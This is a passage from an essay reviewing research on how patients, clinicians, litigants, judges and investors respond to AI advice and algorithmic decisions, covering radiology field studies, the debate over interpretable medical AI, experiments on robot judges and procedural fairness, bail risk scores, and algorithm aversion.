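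AlphaGalileo's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* reports a related experiment with invented advertisements for family doctors. More than 1,200 participants judged doctors who used AI to be less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them, even when the doctors used AI only for administration. Uniqueness neglect can't be the whole explanation, because an AI that schedules appointments can't neglect what is unique about a patient's illness. Patients may take the use of AI as a sign that a doctor cuts corners.

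When people don't know where advice comes from, the preference can reverse. In an MIT study, 300 people rated medical answers without knowing who or what had written them. According to Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), participants found the AI's answers more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. A language model can write like a good doctor whether or not its answer is correct, and most patients don't know enough medicine to tell the difference. A patient who rejects a correct answer because it is labeled as AI might therefore accept a wrong, unlabeled one because it reads well.

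The content of the advice matters too. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarizes five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation when it gave them good news, such as that their symptoms didn't need medical care. This may be sensible caution, since wrongly being told to stay at home could be fatal, while an unnecessary trip to the doctor wastes only an afternoon.

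Beliefs about competence probably explain a good part of the resistance. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave people identical advice on tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm, labelled it as coming from a human or an AI, and told everyone it was 80% accurate. Most participants thought an AI would be better than the average person at dating paintings, and they changed their answers more often when the advice was labelled as AI. For sarcasm, 80% thought humans would do better, and the human label had more effect. Among people who changed their answers, the label made little difference to the size of the change. Vodrahalli and colleagues found similar results with dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a lesion.

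People in these experiments seem to judge whether a source is good at the task before deciding what to do with its advice. If so, a hospital that wants patients to accept an accurate system has to convince them that the system is competent. Printing an accuracy figure may not be enough, because the labels still mattered when participants had been told that both sources were 80% accurate.

### Three radiology departments

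Unlike patients, clinicians can evaluate advice by inspecting the evidence themselves. Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months watching 40 radiologists in three departments of one hospital, and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had an AI tool that had good published results but gave no reasons. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* notes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of radiology AI models, so two of the three departments were using AI for typical purposes.

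Radiologists had to form their own judgment before looking at the AI tool's. In all three departments, the two judgments differed in most cases, which made the radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly changed their minds as a result.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scan in many thin slices | Mammograms from two angles | One X-ray of the hand |
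| Output of the tool | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
| Doctors' own uncertainty | High | High | Fairly low |
| Usual response to a conflict | Investigate, often revise | Glance again, then dismiss | Look at the same X-ray again, rarely revise |

When the AI tool for lung scans circled something unexpected, the radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through neighboring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". One doctor examined three circles in places that had seemed healthy, then accepted two and rejected the third. The doctor never found out why the tool had drawn them, but the scan contained enough evidence to decide whether each spot was a nodule. Radiologists in this department valued the tool so much that when it failed to load one afternoon, one of them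 put the case aside and called a technician.

The breast radiologists' tool also gave them a location to examine, but they each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The tool flagged many harmless spots, and after years of checking such flags and finding nothing, the radiologists had come to see them as a waste of time.

The bone-age tool gave the radiologists less information with which to judge its answers. An answer such as "11 years 8 months" doesn't point to any part of the X-ray, and the radiologists' reference book has only one standard image for each year. They wondered whether the tool was using the wrist, which some of them considered a poor guide, but had no way to find out. The algorithm's developers could produce maps of the areas that mattered most to each result, but the hospital hadn't installed that feature.

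The bone-age case also shows how an accuracy figure can mislead users. Published studies reported that the tool agreed with pediatric radiologists in over 95% of test cases, but at this hospital its estimates roughly matched the radiologists' only about a third of the time. The 95% figure measures agreement on whether a child's bone age is normal or abnormal, and two estimates can differ by a year while both fall in the normal range. A radiologist who compares exact ages will therefore often think the tool is wrong, even if these differences almost never change the diagnosis.

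Lebovitz and colleagues found that doctors can respond very differently to AI tools that are similarly opaque and apparently accurate. The three departments they studied differed in time pressure, the richness of the images and what the tools produced, so the study can't establish which difference mattered most. It also didn't measure whether patients did better where doctors used the AI.

### What radiologists do with a prediction

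*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight professional radiologists gave to AI predictions and how good their final judgments were. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI didn't have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

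Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated its evidence as independent of their own. The second error can make a radiologist far too confident. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain disease, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. The AI also reports the disease, and its report is also four times as common in patients who have it. A radiologist who treats the two signs as independent will raise the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its report adds no information, and the odds are only 4:9, a probability of 31%.

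Clinicians can also give AI advice too much weight. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers a study by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and colleagues of how an algorithm's verdict changes a radiologist's judgment, including when the verdict is wrong. Better AI makes fewer mistakes, which makes the remaining ones harder to catch. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Smithsonian Magazine that even a system more reliable than a skilled radiologist will make some errors that a human wouldn't. The same article cites a Swedish study published in 2026 as evidence that AI can help doctors spot signs of breast cancer that are hard to detect, so the lack of improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found isn't inevitable.

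### Is validated accuracy enough?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors shouldn't insist on explanations from a system that has proved accurate, because much of medicine already works without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still aren't certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Clinical judgment can be just as opaque. When a doctor adjusts a treatment because a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, colleagues may not be able to reconstruct the reasoning and might not reach the same conclusion.

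London adds that relying on plausible explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long favored radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Choosing a less accurate system because its reasoning seems sound could repeat this mistake. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless concrete evidence shows that the benefits make up for the extra errors.

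A well-known case seems to count against this view. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, which was true only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used these predictions to decide who needed intensive care, it would have put asthma patients in danger. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

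London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, and that using it for a different decision would be the mistake. The remedy is to test a system for the exact decision it will inform and to discourage other uses. This is good advice, but people can only test for problems they have thought of, and the asthma problem is much easier to notice in a model that people can read.

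Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, object that accurate advice helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it properly. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 20 patients in 100. An opaque system could correct 16 of these errors, but doctors accept only a quarter of its corrections, so 4 patients benefit. An interpretable system could correct only 10, but doctors accept 60% of them, so 6 benefit. If neither system misleads doctors who were already right, the less accurate one does more good. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that always putting accuracy first can also be a prejudice that kills patients.

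Hatherley and colleagues add that clinicians don't always put accuracy first. In an earlier study they cite, some pathologists only wanted an AI to point out suspicious regions, which they would then assess themselves. And even if clinicians' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, Hatherley and colleagues think developers have reason to satisfy it, because an unused system helps nobody. But that reason only holds if the prejudice is hard to change. If a day of training would get doctors to use the more accurate system, it would be better to train them.

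Hatherley and colleagues doubt that adding explanations to an opaque system afterward gives doctors both accuracy and an understanding of how the system works, because such explanations only approximate what it does. A highlighted region on a scan also gives a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis little reason to change their mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions.

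The field evidence supports Hatherley and colleagues' main premise. At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, two of the three departments made little use of AI tools with good published results, although an AI researcher there thought explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI predictions brought no improvement on average because of how radiologists used them.

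But neither study shows that interpretability would solve these problems. The lung radiologists made good use of an opaque tool because they could check its claims against the scan. An explanation wouldn't necessarily have fixed the errors Agarwal and colleagues found, since a radiologist can understand why an AI suspects a disease and still give its prediction too little weight. An explanation could help with the other error by revealing that the AI relied on the same shadow as the radiologist, but only if it accurately reflected how the AI made its prediction.

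London's position is also more defensible than it first appears, because London wants hospitals to adopt a system only after trials have compared it with standard care and measured results that matter to patients. A system that doctors ignore or misuse will do badly in such a trial, however accurate it is on its own. Both sides can therefore agree that hospitals should test doctors and AI together, but they still disagree about what to do when an accurate system fails that test. Hatherley and colleagues would consider a more interpretable system, while London's reasoning would also allow the hospital to change how doctors use the accurate one, or to let it handle some cases alone.

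Others question London's comparison of AI with drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets out the objection that trial results carry over to new settings less well for AI than for drugs, since a model can perform worse even in another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* instead compares AI with X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because operators need to understand how the machines can fail. London answers the first objection by proposing to test systems on data from many settings and keep auditing them after adoption. That can work where hospitals learn what happened to their patients, but the breast imaging department often didn't learn this.

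*“Just” accuracy?* (2022) accepts much of London's argument but holds that procedural fairness requires explanations when AI allocates scarce medical resources. A patient who doesn't get a kidney has a claim to know why, even if the kidney went to the right person. Most of the citizens' jurors voted against this position in the kidney case, but none of them had just been denied a transplant.

### Who answers for a mistake

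Another reason clinicians want advice they can understand is that they remain responsible for the decision. One of the lung radiologists doubted that anyone would look less closely at a scan because of AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". *AI in medical diagnosis* (Gondocs and Dorfler, 2024) reports that responsibility and explainability were two of the four main themes in interviews with dermatologists about working with AI.

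In a malpractice case, a court generally asks whether the doctor acted as a competent colleague would have. A doctor who followed an opaque system can point to its record but can't explain why its advice made sense for this patient. The court also knows that the patient was harmed, and the experiments on outcome bias found that people tend to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. So a doctor may be legally safer relying on reasons that colleagues would recognize, even if following the system would help more patients on average.

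The lack of an explanation matters most when the AI finds nothing wrong. If a radiologist is worried about a spot on a mammogram but trusts a tool that didn't mark it, and the spot turns out to be cancer, the radiologist's only defense is the tool's unexplained result. Few people will object if the radiologist orders a biopsy and the spot is harmless. One breast radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that the tool's all-clear could never be a reason to skip a biopsy. Under that rule, an AI can lead to additional tests but can't spare patients unnecessary ones, however accurate it becomes.

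Patients may undergo more tests than they need. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back for more imaging because of a spot that the tool had not marked. A colleague judged the spot benign from the new images. Lebovitz and colleagues saw this happen repeatedly, but without long-term records they can't say whether the tool was right in each case.

Liability also gives doctors a reason not to ignore a warning, because the AI's mark on the scan could later be used as evidence against them. Yet the breast radiologists routinely dismissed such marks. They had many false alarms and little time, and a remote chance of a lawsuit evidently didn't outweigh the work of investigating each mark. The incentive would be stronger if courts came to expect competent doctors to follow AI.

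Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors might investigate AI results more carefully if they had to state their reasons for overruling them. But such a rule could also backfire by giving a radiologist with three minutes per patient a good reason to agree with the AI, since only disagreement would require a written justification.

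## Law: hearings, reasons and the fairness of a decision

People have more reason to judge a court by its procedure than to judge a radiologist that way, partly because court decisions are harder to check. A later scan can show whether a diagnosis was right, but no later event shows whether a robber should have gone to prison for eight years or twelve. Bail decisions can be checked only when the judge releases the defendant, because the court then finds out whether that person comes back. Nobody learns what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released. Courts also disappoint at least one side in most cases and still need that side to comply.

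### Why people who lose may still accept a decision

Psychologists explain procedural fairness with procedural justice theory. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker based the theory on self-interest, arguing that people want to present their case because it gives them some influence over the result. Allan Lind, Tom Tyler and others later found that influence was only part of the reason. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews studies in which people thought a procedure was fairer if they had a say, even when their views had little effect on the decision. People take the chance to speak, which researchers call "voice", as a sign that they count as members of the community, but only if they also feel that someone listened.

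Voice is one of several things people look for. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) distinguishes how authorities reach decisions, which should be neutral, open and aimed at accuracy, from how they treat people, which should show dignity and respect. Giving reasons helps with the first because it suggests the judge considered both sides without bias. Losers ask for reasons more often than winners, and are more likely to accept reasons that seem sincere and specific. Tyler's research suggests that people who think a court treated them fairly are more willing to accept its ruling, and that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair.

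This theory's prediction about AI isn't obvious, because a computer may seem more neutral than a judge but may also seem to treat a person as a row of data. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants saw a picture suggesting that their local police force had few Black officers. These participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer. People who doubt that a human decision-maker is neutral may therefore prefer a machine.

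Fair procedures make authorities seem legitimate partly because people expect such procedures to get more cases right. A defendant who wants a hearing may want respect, but may also want to correct a wrong date in the police report.

Legal philosophers make a claim about what a court is rather than how people feel about it. Lon Fuller argued that adjudication is distinctive because it lets the affected party take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. He wrote that anything that destroys the meaning of this participation destroys the integrity of adjudication. Jeremy Waldron similarly holds that governing people by law respects them because it treats them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. On these accounts, a machine that can't respond to reasons can't adjudicate, even if all its verdicts are correct.

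Whether machines can respond to reasons is partly an empirical question. Chen and colleagues point to earlier reading-comprehension systems whose accuracy fell from over 75% to 7% when researchers inserted ungrammatical distractions into a text. This evidence is dated, because current language models are much better at summarizing and answering arguments. Fuller's requirement is still harder to meet than Tyler's, because a litigant's feelings can't show that it has been met. A system could hold a long, courteous hearing that leaves the litigant satisfied and then ignore the transcript, in which case no argument could have changed the verdict.

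### A hearing before a robot judge

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments, with samples that matched the American population, to find out whether people think an AI judge can be fair. In the first, 1,710 people read about John Smith, who was seeking a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The story also varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided the case, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to understand or too complex to describe in simple terms.

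The descriptions gave the two kinds of judge similar abilities. In the bail story, both could predict "to a very high degree of accuracy" whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. If the decision was interpretable, participants read that the judge had used a flowchart and that anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered.

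Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Replacing the human with an algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.466 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.297 and an interpretable decision by 0.305. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between people's objections to an algorithm in sentencing and in a dispute over a smudged lens, although they had thought that people might object more in sentencing because it requires moral judgment.

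The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants, so that it could better detect whether hearings matter more before a human. This time the algorithm lowered ratings by 0.578, while a hearing added 0.287 and an interpretable decision 0.295. An algorithm that offers both therefore ends up almost level with a human judge who offers neither:

−0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 = 0.004

This sum uses average effects, which could mislead if hearings or clear decisions help human judges more than algorithms. For a closer calculation, the table shows the ratings implied by the published regression coefficients, assuming that a hearing has the same effect whether or not the decision is interpretable.

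| Calculated fairness rating | Neither | Hearing only | Interpretable only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.42 | 4.78 | 4.76 | 5.12 |
| Algorithm | 3.95 | 4.17 | 4.21 | 4.43 |

The algorithm with both safeguards is still seen as about as fair as the human with neither. Chen and colleagues also found no significant difference in a direct comparison, though with about 630 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.2 points in either direction. They call this "algorithmic offsetting" and suggest it could be useful where human judges are too busy to hold hearings. But a human judge who offers both safeguards is still rated about 0.7 points fairer than an algorithm that does the same, so a court that can hold proper hearings before human judges gains nothing in perceived fairness by switching.

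Participants also never saw the flowchart or followed its reasoning. They only read that John or anyone else could do so, so the 0.295 points measure how much that promise appealed to them. A real flowchart might have reassured them less if, for instance, it had given heavy weight to John's neighborhood. They were also all judging a stranger's case, and someone who has just spent a night in jail might feel differently about explaining themselves to a computer.

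### What people think the machine lacks

After rating fairness, participants in the second experiment estimated how often the judge's decisions were correct. They also rated how thoroughly the judge had considered the facts, how well the judge had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he'd had a good opportunity to make his arguments. Chen and colleagues used these answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate belief. If people rated algorithms as less fair only because they thought algorithms made more mistakes, people who gave a human and an algorithm the same accuracy estimate would rate them as equally fair.

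Perceived accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the fairness gap, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0% and voice for 2.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's objections to AI judges are mostly about the quality of the decision, and that the gap could shrink or even reverse where algorithms prove more accurate.

Voice may still matter, since hearings clearly raised fairness ratings, by about half as much as replacing the algorithm with a human did. The analysis explains why people rated humans and algorithms differently, and voice can explain little of that difference if people think both judges give John about the same chance to speak.

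The analysis also assumes, with no way to check, that nothing else affects both what people believe about the judge and how they rate fairness. Chen and colleagues adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but a general unease about computers could lower every answer. The question order adds to this concern, because participants rated fairness first, and those who had just called the algorithm unfair may have given it a low accuracy estimate to be consistent.

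Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a different pattern. They surveyed 1,598 Americans about predicting where violent crime will occur, admitting students to a school and assigning refugees to towns. Each participant read about one of four ways of making these decisions, without learning the outcome of any case. The table shows the average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Who decides | Fairness | Accuracy |
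|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Human who always does their own analysis as well as seeing the computer's | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human who usually relies on the computer's analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Computer alone | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People thought the computer alone was less fair than the human alone, but the difference in perceived accuracy was not statistically significant. Beliefs about accuracy therefore can't explain much of their dislike of fully automated decisions. These beliefs do help explain why people liked the closest collaboration best, which they expected to make the fewest mistakes.

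The two experiments may have produced different results because John Smith always lost, while Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants didn't know who had won. Seeing someone lose may make people wonder whether the machine got it wrong. Neither experiment tested this explanation. If Hermstrüwer and Langenbach are right, though, proving that an algorithm is accurate won't be enough to make people accept it as a judge.

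Keeping a human involved seems to help more. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, gave 264 people a legal decision and varied what they read about its source. Participants rated AI judges as significantly less fair than human judges, both in their procedure and in how they treat people, but they rated a human and an AI working together about the same as a human alone. This is encouraging for AI advisors, which leave the decision to a person. But in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, an official who usually adopted the computer's analysis seemed about as fair as one who did all the work. An agency could therefore get most of the public approval that comes with human judgment while using very little human judgment.

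The preference for humans isn't universal either. In Choi and Chao's study of a workplace dispute, the losers rated an AI as fairer than a manager. A manager might have favorites, whereas people expect a judge to be a neutral stranger, so an AI's apparent neutrality may matter more in the office than in court.

### Reasons people can read

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed participants the actual reasons for a decision. They gave 4,250 people in Germany letters with official decisions on three requests: an asylum seeker's transfer to another city, a child's place in a bilingual daycare center and a student's admission to a master's program. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

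The letters also differed in how much they explained. Some gave only the decision, and others added that the office had followed the applicable regulations, without giving reasons. Others stated the general criteria, and the most detailed ones applied the criteria to the case. In the daycare example, one version told the mother that the centers she had chosen were full, and another told her that she could have had a place if she had considered centers farther away.

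Reasons about the individual case made both officials' and automated decisions seem fairer, but helped automated decisions more. A letter that explained what had caused the decision raised fairness ratings by 1.22 points on a seven-point scale if the decision was automated and by 0.82 if an official had made it. The fairness gap between officials and computers fell from at least 0.47 points without individual reasons to about 0.2 with them, and almost disappeared for university admission. This may be because people assume that an official has looked at their file but need evidence that a computer has.

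Even the empty reference to regulations raised ratings, by 0.39 points for officials and 0.30 for computers. When an official decided on university admission, the reference raised ratings as much as individual reasons did. People evidently give some credit for an explanation even when it is empty. The experiment also didn't vary whether the reasons were true. A letter saying that daycare centers were full would presumably have seemed just as fair if the computer had actually rejected the mother because of her surname.

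Participants didn't always prefer the more useful reasons. The letter advising the mother to consider distant centers gave her more to act on than the letter saying the nearby ones were full, yet participants rated the second letter as fairer. Perhaps the advice sounded as if it blamed her for the refusal. The jurors who wanted rejected applicants to learn from explanations may have overlooked that people don't always welcome that kind of explanation.

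### When the result colors the process

People often don't judge the fairness of a process separately from the result, though all these experiments assume they can. Henning and Langenbach asked separately whether the decision was fair and whether the office had treated the applicant appropriately, and the two answers correlated at 0.88.

People in Chen and colleagues' study may also have rated a procedure as less fair when it seemed to reach the wrong answer. With a human deciding, the average rating was 3.59 for the camera dispute, 4.63 for bail and 4.97 for sentencing. These differences are larger than the gap between ratings of humans and algorithms. Chen and colleagues suggest that Americans may distrust private arbitration, which decided the camera dispute. But the John in that dispute also seemed to have a good case, since he had photographed the smudge and sent in discolored pictures.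 The John in the sentencing case wanted a lighter sentence after causing a bank teller's fatal heart attack during a robbery.

In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) directly measured how outcomes affect whether people see a decision as legitimate. Across nine online surveys, over 4,200 people read short descriptions of companies using algorithms to choose ads or songs, remove videos, hire staff or pay insurance claims. They rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, from −100 to 100. A bad outcome, such as not getting the job, lowered the rating by 43.9 points.

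"Outcome" here mixes accuracy with favorability. Rejecting a job applicant may be the right decision, but a music app that plays songs its user dislikes has clearly made a mistake. The outcome had a larger effect for ads and songs, at about 60 points, than for hiring and insurance, at about 27. Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect computers to get easy decisions right and punish them when they don't. If so, what looks like self-interest is partly a reasonable inference from a visible mistake.

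The right to appeal to a review board partly made up for a bad outcome, raising the average rating of such decisions from −4 to 18. It hardly changed the rating of decisions with good outcomes, which went from 33 to 36. Procedural justice theory predicts this difference, since people who got what they wanted have no reason to appeal. In the survey that added only safeguards, people rated decisions slightly lower if the company had used a weaker safeguard (hiring someone to oversee the algorithm, having an outside firm audit it or assessing its impact) than if it had only told people that a computer had decided.

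When the algorithm had partly relied on race, the average rating was −34 even if the outcome was good, and an appeal raised it only to −25. Using the day of the week, which is arbitrary but not discriminatory, also lowered ratings substantially. So people care how an algorithm decides, at least when they learn that it used something it shouldn't have. Martin and Waldman conclude that governments should limit what data algorithms may use, as well as requiring procedural safeguards. Some of their comparisons are between separate surveys run over four months, so differences between the groups of respondents may account for part of the effects.

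In another experiment, reported in *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) had 929 people in Germany enter their preferences for work tasks, working hours, a garden plot and a daycare place. A supposed AI then gave each person what they wanted in two of the four cases, chosen at random, and something else in the other two. Before the result, participants saw either no explanation, a short summary of the factors the AI had considered, or a technical description with a diagram of a neural network.

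People who got what they wanted rated even the procedure as fairer, although it was the same for everyone. The explanations had no effect on perceived fairness, trust or willingness to accept the decision, even among people who lost, whom explanations should help most according to procedural justice theory. Participants also thought the AI was fairer at tasks they considered more mechanical.

Chance determined who got what in the garden-plot study, so the favorable results must have caused the higher ratings. Esch and colleagues couldn't establish this in their study of real seminar topics, but the students had to live with their topics, whereas the people choosing garden plots knew that the choice was hypothetical. Esch and colleagues also found evidence that the decision-maker made no difference, since the students' fairness ratings were about five times as likely if the decision-maker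 had no effect as if it had one. Lecturers who claimed to have assigned the topics themselves paused for two or three minutes to make the claim believable.

Appeals and letters with individual reasons helped in the experiments above, while a neural network diagram and a lecturer's assurance of fairness did not. An appeal can change the result, and an individual reason shows why this person was refused. A general diagram of the system does neither, so someone who has lost can do little with it, as Thibaut and Walker's account would suggest. Chen and colleagues' flowchart seems to be an exception, but their participants read that it would let John see how each factor affected his own case.

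### What judges do with risk scores

AI mostly advises American judges rather than replacing them, typically by scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a trial court could use such a score in sentencing without violating due process. Eric Loomis had objected that the company behind COMPAS, the scoring tool, kept the tool's method secret. The court replied that he could check the records and answers that went into his score, even if he couldn't see how the tool combined them.

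The court also limited how judges can use the score. It can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must give other reasons that support the sentence. The report that contains the score has to warn them about its weaknesses, including the secrecy. These rules protect recognizable reasoning, but they can also hide the score's influence. Because other reasons must support the sentence, the score either changes nothing or influences the judge in a way that the stated reasons don't reveal. A defendant could receive a sensible explanation that omits the score's role, even if the score added two years to the sentence.

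The potential gains from following predictions are large. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used New York City records to simulate an algorithm that decides whom to release before trial. They estimated that it could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime, which they measured mainly by missed court dates. But the estimate assumes that the algorithm's rankings determine who goes free.

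Actual judges followed scores much less closely. Stevenson (2018, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*) studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, which made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and they gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose somewhat. Supporters had hoped the law would reduce the number of people in jail without increasing crime, but it did not achieve both.

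*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found something similar in Virginia, where judges saw risk scores when sentencing people for certain felonies. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are especially likely to reoffend.

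Not all of that leniency is error. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people are less to blame for what they do. A risk score doesn't measure blame, even when it predicts reoffending correctly. A judge who overrules a correct score may be pursuing another legitimate aim, unlike a radiologist who misses a cancer by overruling a correct AI. Accuracy at predicting crime is therefore an incomplete measure of how good the advice is, and a judge's refusal to follow it isn't necessarily algorithm aversion.

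### Advice from a lawyer or a language model

A tenant who asks a lawyer whether the landlord can keep the deposit isn't submitting to anyone's authority, and the lawyer doesn't have to be neutral between tenant and landlord. Much of what makes a court seem fair is therefore irrelevant, and the tenant mainly needs to know whether the advice is right.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) compared legal advice from lawyers and from a language model in three experiments with 288 people in total. In two of the experiments, participants who didn't know who had written the advice said they were more willing to act on the language model's. Participants who did know were about as willing to follow either, so knowing the source removed the model's advantage. In the third experiment, participants told the two kinds of text apart better than chance, but far from perfectly.

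These participants had to judge the advice by how it read, since most had no way to check whether it was legally correct. They were not treating the model as an unfair judge. The people in the MIT study who trusted wrong medical answers from an AI were in the same position. Mistakes in legal advice can also be discovered late. A tenant who follows wrong advice about a deadline may find out only when a court refuses to hear the case.

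## Finance: visible errors, noisy returns and control over advice

A share-price forecast turns out right or wrong on a known date, and clients can count what they gained or lost. Results are therefore easier to see in finance than in medicine, where confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy, or in criminal sentencing, where people may disagree about what is fair. But luck affects returns so much that one good or bad year is weak evidence of an advisor's skill.

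### How long a track record needs to be

Suppose one advisor correctly predicts 55% of the time whether the market will rise or fall next month, while another guesses and is right 50% of the time. Over a year, the guesser has a 39% chance of getting at least seven of the twelve forecasts right, and the skilled advisor has a 53% chance, so a client who sees seven correct forecasts learns very little about which advisor made them.

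A more careful client might hire only an advisor whose record a guesser would have at most a 5% chance of matching. The client might also want an 80% chance of recognizing the skilled advisor. After *n* forecasts, the guesser's share of correct answers varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √*n*. The skilled advisor's share varies around 55% with a standard deviation of 0.497 ÷ √*n*. The client's cut-off has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 50% and 0.84 standard deviations below 55%, so the gap between the two advisors must satisfy

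0.05 = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) ÷ √*n*

This gives an *n* of about 617, so the client would need 51 years of results at one forecast a month, or about two and a half years at one every trading day. By the same standard, about two dozen scans with known results would be enough to tell the stroke system in the opening example, which is right 95% of the time, from one that is right 75% of the time.

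The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent and that every mistake costs the same. An advisor who is right 55% of the time can still lose money if the average loss is larger than the average gain.

A lender that makes thousands of loans a year can collect enough results to judge a model, though it may have to wait years to see who defaults. Someone saving for retirement sees too few results to do this and has to rely on statistics from other people's accounts, the advisor's reasons or the reputation of the institution behind the advice.

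*Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) presents an experiment designed to test the effect of reputation. Participants see the same recommendation from either a bank or an independent provider, then divide money between cash, bonds and shares. The February 2026 draft describes its results as simulated placeholders, so it doesn't yet show whether the bank's name makes a difference.

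### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

People often give up on an algorithm after far fewer than 617 forecasts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict how well MBA students had done, based on their applications, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Each participant first saw how the model's forecasts turned out, how a human's did (in most of the studies, the participant's own), both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their cash bonus.

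The model did better than people in all five studies. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the airline rankings. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better. Yet these participants were among the least likely to choose it, less likely than people who had never seen it perform.

Chance explains part of this. In the first study, participants saw only 15 forecasts of each kind, and the published sample sizes imply that 29 of 90 didn't see the model do better. But even those who did were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen its forecasts. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that tested it.

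In the first study, seeing the model err lowered participants' confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, while seeing their own errors didn't significantly lower their confidence in themselves. They ended up about equally confident in the model and themselves, and most then bet on themselves.

Participants had read that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model, and then saw it miss by an average of 23 percentiles. It was reasonable for anyone who had expected better to lose some confidence in the model, but participants made a mistake when they replaced it with a forecaster who missed by an average of 27 percentiles.

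Beliefs about how algorithms work may also contribute. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people tend to think algorithms weigh information more consistently, but that humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. Someone who believes this will expect a human to learn from an error and an algorithm to keep making errors. Their judgment of the results therefore depends partly on their beliefs about the process.

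### Why other experiments found the opposite

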